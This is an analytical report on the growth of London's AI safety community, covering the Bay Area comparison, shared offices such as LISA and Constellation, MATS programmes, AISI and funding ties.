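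Cambridge shows how much these figures depend on who is counting. *Estimating the current and future number of AI safety*, an earlier version of the same analysis, found 21 research fellows at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence but counted only five, because many worked at other organisations. The 2025 list gives the centre 25 people. A researcher there replied that perhaps a quarter of them (about six) worked on the governance of very advanced AI, so the centre's apparent fivefold growth is probably not real.

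Other sources provide little information about cities. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers research papers up to the end of 2023, ranks the US first among countries, followed by China, the UK, Germany and Canada. It uses a very broad definition of AI safety. Berg, who worked on a survey of alignment researchers, said the survey asked about geography but the write-up mostly left out the answers.

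#### Before LISA

The 2025 list gives founding years, which allow a rough comparison with 2022. Technical organisations that existed by 2022, including two that have since closed, had 184 staff in the Bay Area, 40 in London, 15 in Cambridge and 12 in Oxford. These are mostly 2025 staff numbers, so they overstate how many people worked in each city in 2022, and the ratio is more useful. London's older organisations have about a fifth as many staff as the Bay Area's, while London's organisations as a whole have 44% as many.

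London's 2025 total was 120 technical staff. Of these, 40 were at Google DeepMind and Conjecture, and the other 80 worked for organisations that began in 2023 or later. In the Bay Area, only about 96 of the 270 technical staff worked for organisations that new.

### The two Berkeley offices

Constellation, which started in 2021, is a better precedent for LISA than FAR Labs, which opened in March 2023, only six months before LISA. Lightcone closed its Berkeley office that same month. FAR AI had been one of the office's main users, so FAR Labs was probably in part a replacement for it.

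| | Constellation | FAR Labs | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 200 people a week, on five floors | About 30 members in 2023, later over 40 | 80 to 100 people in late 2024 |
| Users | Dozens of organisations from charities, universities, companies and government | FAR AI, AI Impacts, MATS and independent researchers in December 2023 | Apollo, IAPS, Tarbell and several training programmes in 2026 |
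| Programmes | Runs several large fellowships | Visitor programmes and member training | Mostly hosts other people's programmes |

LISA's space in King's Cross could hold a larger community than Constellation's if LISA fills it. Hundreds of researchers make short visits to Constellation each year, in addition to those who stay longer. The information on Constellation's size comes from two of its job adverts, *Program Coordinator (UX)* and *Site Operations Lead*.

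The biggest difference between Constellation and LISA is that Constellation does more itself. It pairs new researchers with senior advisers in its Astra Fellowship, pays established researchers to visit for three to six months, and gives new organisations office space and operational help. Its staff also support fellowships for Anthropic and OpenAI, and one team arranges visits for senior decision-makers who want to learn about AI risks. The Constellation Institute, the charity behind the office, lists 33 staff. LISA had five in early 2025, and could be that small because ARENA, LASR Labs and Pivotal ran their own courses.

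This gives Constellation more control over who comes and what they do, but requires it to raise more money and manage more people. LISA can change its mix of programmes more cheaply, but is more vulnerable when one leaves, as MATS seems to have done.

FAR Labs is closer to an ordinary shared office. When it invited applications from the public, it said that most of its members came from four anchor organisations, and that it wanted to give members a quiet, professional place to work and a community. According to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), MATS was using the space at the end of that year, so the same programme was a major user of hubs in both cities. FAR Labs later had over 40 members, according to *Co-working Space Manager*, another job advert.

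Open Philanthropy paid for much of FAR Labs, as it did for LISA. Good Ventures lists a grant of $1.7 million over three years, or about $14,000 a year for each of 40 members.

Constellation makes a stronger public claim about results than LISA does. It says some papers "only exist because their authors met" there. It features four papers, including *Subliminal Learning*, about models passing on behavioural traits through hidden signals in training data, but doesn't say which of the four began with a meeting at the office.

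### Moving between the two centres

#### Programmes

MATS at first used London only for people continuing their research after the Berkeley programme. By summer 2025, fellows could do the main programme in either city. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 98 fellows and 57 mentors, with most fellows in Berkeley. Those who chose London usually wanted to be near their mentor or preferred to work in the UK.

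MATS also offered London to people who had trouble getting an American visa. But it arranged visas only for Berkeley, so the London option helped only people who could already work in Britain or get permission on their own. This weakens the founders' argument that easier British immigration rules brought programmes to London. The argument still has some support, because LASR Labs helps foreign participants get visas through a British scheme called Government Authorised Exchange.

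The arrangement has grown since then. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and listed AISI, Anthropic and Redwood Research among the groups that fellows could join. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a ten-week programme in Berkeley and London that ended on 4 December. MATS's *Summer 2022*, a page that MATS has updated with its current terms, says that fellows who continue can work mainly from either the London or the Berkeley office, so a fellow can start in one city and continue in the other.

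#### People

Two members of LISA's first advisory board moved to larger employers with offices in London, as a successful local centre should allow. Jamie Bernardi appears to have joined AISI, and Callum McDougall, formerly of ARENA, now works at Google DeepMind. A third member, Henry Sleight, who built up the MATS programme in London, now works for Constellation, which is based in Berkeley. Constellation has also hired others with experience in Britain's AI safety programmes: Peter Wallich from AISI, Morgan Simpson from Pivotal, and Olivia Benoit, who had been executive director of Meridian in Cambridge.

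People also come the other way, though often for shorter stays. Adam Gleave and Joseph Miller of FAR AI, for example, visited LISA. Short visits can spread ideas without anyone changing jobs, so counting only permanent moves would miss much of the exchange between the cities.

#### Organisations

MATS, Apollo and the largest AI companies all have staff in both London and the Bay Area. 80,000 Hours also hires in both, and in a 2026 advert it offered £84,000 to £109,000 in London and $136,000 to $176,000 in the Bay Area for the same recruiting job. At $1.31 to the pound, the London salary is about a fifth lower, so a charity that can do its work in either place saves money by hiring in London.

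Not every organisation keeps a strong base in both London and San Francisco. BlueDot Impact, for example, has moved most of its staff to San Francisco. Such moves are a particular risk for London because its most successful organisations are the ones with the money and contacts to leave.

#### AISI's San Francisco office

In May 2024, AISI announced that it would open an office in San Francisco. TechRadar's *UK AI Safety Institute to open new US office* reported that the London team then had just over 30 staff and that the new office would open that summer with a technical team under a research director.

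AISI said in *Announcing our San Francisco office* that it wanted to hire people who lived in California, and to work more closely with its American counterpart and with other researchers. It also wanted to engage with the large AI companies in London and San Francisco, according to a statement quoted in CoStar's *British governments AI safety branch plans first US hub in San Francisco*.

The decision is evidence that London's talent pool was not enough, even for an employer with government money and DeepMind nearby. AISI didn't disclose the office's planned size, and it isn't clear how many people have worked there since. But the headquarters stayed in London and kept growing, so AISI was expanding beyond London rather than withdrawing from it.

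### How Oxford and Cambridge use London

Oxford was one of the field's main centres before LISA. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the university, operated there from 2005 to 2024, and GovAI also began in Oxford. London had already started to grow as a centre before the institute closed, so the closure can't have caused that growth, but it did make Oxford a weaker alternative. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, an opinion piece, still lists Oxford among the five cities with most of the field's talent and gives Cambridge only an honourable mention. The 2025 figures show about the same number of staff in each city.

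People at both universities seem to use London mostly for meetings and part-time collaboration. For one dinner, LISA invited 30 fellows from two Cambridge programmes, one run by ERA and the other on AI and biosecurity. It asked guests about their projects in advance and used the answers to decide who sat together. The dinner ran from six to eight in the evening, early enough for guests to return to Cambridge that night.

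Research supervision creates longer-lasting links between the cities. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, who is affiliated with Cambridge and Anthropic, has supervised a team at LASR Labs. Some LASR alumni have joined Geodesic Research in Cambridge, so training in London also leads to jobs there. LISA's link with Oxford began with James Fox, who was a doctoral student there.

In a testimonial for LISA, Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation argued that London needed a shared space partly because Oxford and Cambridge were so close. He wanted it to be open to people of any affiliation. There are no public figures for how many people travel in or how often, but LISA could easily collect them from its door records.

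London does not seem to have drawn all the safety researchers away from Oxford and Cambridge. A researcher with a university post can't usually move it to Old Street, and Cambridge still has its own organisations and fellowships. Together, the three cities had about 287 safety staff in the 2025 list, not far below the Bay Area's 335. But a 15-minute conversation is much harder to arrange between Oxford and London than between two floors of a building in Berkeley, so the combined total makes the region look more connected than it is.

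### What caused London's growth

The order of events rules out some explanations for particular changes.

| Change in London | When | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| MATS scholars get funded office space | October 2022 | Open Philanthropy's grant |
| ARENA and Apollo start | 2023, before LISA opens | MATS's network and new funding |
| Government builds a large testing team | From 2023 | AISI and the taskforce before it |
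| Several small organisations and courses share an office | From September 2023 | LISA |
| MATS runs its main programme in both cities | By summer 2025 | MATS's growth and mentors in London |
| Anthropic and OpenAI take much larger offices | 2026 | The companies' own expansion |

Google DeepMind's presence in London since 2010 explains why the city already had experienced researchers when the field began to grow, but not why so many new organisations appeared in 2023. Its contribution probably increased later. In early 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reported more safety-relevant adverts from Google DeepMind over the previous year, and fewer from OpenAI.

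Funding and interest rose across the whole field. 80,000 Hours posted an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. Some of that increase came from 80,000 Hours getting better at finding jobs, but the field was clearly hiring more. This growth can explain why London grew, but not why it grew faster than the Bay Area. That required someone to spend the new money in London, and Open Philanthropy was doing so almost a year before LISA opened.

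AISI added the most technical staff, and it accounts for 50 of the 80 people in London's newer organisations. It needed to be near ministers, so it would almost certainly have been in London even if LISA had never existed. AISI can't be the reason LISA began either, because The Org's *Ryan Kidd* dates LISA's founding to March 2023, eight months before Sunak announced the institute.

LISA can be credited with at most 29 of the 80, and only by counting everyone at Apollo as well as its own staff and related programmes. That is far too generous, since Apollo started before the office opened and could have rented space elsewhere. But the count leaves out many of the people LISA was set up to help, such as independent researchers, new arrivals and those on short courses. LISA probably made it easier for them to stay in London and for programmes to keep coming back.

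*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* describes how a local community struggles to grow without an office, while an office is hard to justify without a community. London had partly solved this problem before LISA opened because a group was already working in Moorgate.

The American companies' expansion came too late to explain the growth in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI already had offices in London when LISA announced itself, but they didn't sign for their much larger ones until 2026. Their hiring could be the biggest cause of growth from now on, though many of those jobs will have nothing to do with safety.

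### An independent centre or a branch of the Bay Area?

Of London's 120 technical AI safety staff in 2025, 51 (43%) worked for AISI or ARIA, which the British government funds. Another 30 worked for Google DeepMind, which started in London but has a Californian parent company. The other 39 worked for Apollo, Conjecture and LISA, all of which had received money from Open Philanthropy, though Conjecture's known grants were for hosting MATS and ARENA rather than for its own research.

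#### Funding and control

The smaller organisations depend heavily on decisions made in the Bay Area. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, and the fellowship it offers through MATS is in the Bay Area. London has some influence in return, since Jake Mendel, one of the team's grantmakers in California, used to be a researcher at Apollo. However, a large funder in Britain would help London's organisations more than this connection does.

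Many founders came through the same network. MATS says about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo and Leap Labs. LISA's founders and trustees also have close ties to MATS and FAR AI. This part of London's community began as a branch of California's, and its funding and leadership still tie it there.

AISI began as part of the British government, so it can hire researchers in London without a grant from an American charity.

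#### Research and priorities

London's clearest original contribution is government testing of advanced AI models, where the Bay Area has followed its lead. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that ten other countries have since set up bodies like AISI, often with British help, and that AI safety charities around the world have adopted AISI's testing tools.

London is harder to credit for Apollo's main subject, how an AI might hide its aims. Researchers in Berkeley and Oxford had described this in theory by 2019, before Apollo existed. Apollo turned the concern into experiments on real models. This important work is typical of how the two cities share research agendas, with people in one place developing ideas that began elsewhere.

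*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues that the British and Bay Area communities already have "distinct identities and priorities", and that debate between them improves the work of both. It gives no examples, but the 2025 staff list offers some support. Non-technical staff made up 37% of London's total and 19% of the Bay Area's. If GovAI were counted in London, the city's share would be 48%. With that many governance specialists, London probably spends more time on what states should do, while the Bay Area, with its many AI companies and technical groups, has more reason to ask what the companies should do.

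#### Dependence on American technology

Even AISI relies on Bay Area companies for the models it tests. In *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, Dacombe (2026) described the early access that AISI lost in September as a system of patronage that depended on American companies and, officials suspected, the US government.

New funding from Nvidia, the American chipmaker, may deepen this dependence. *Nvidia's $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* (Koopman, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company was investing $250 million in British AI safety research, which drew warnings about relying on foreign technology. The investment came too late to explain London's earlier growth. It could give researchers an alternative to Coefficient Giving, a Californian charity, but the money would still come from California, from a company that sells chips to the AI industry.
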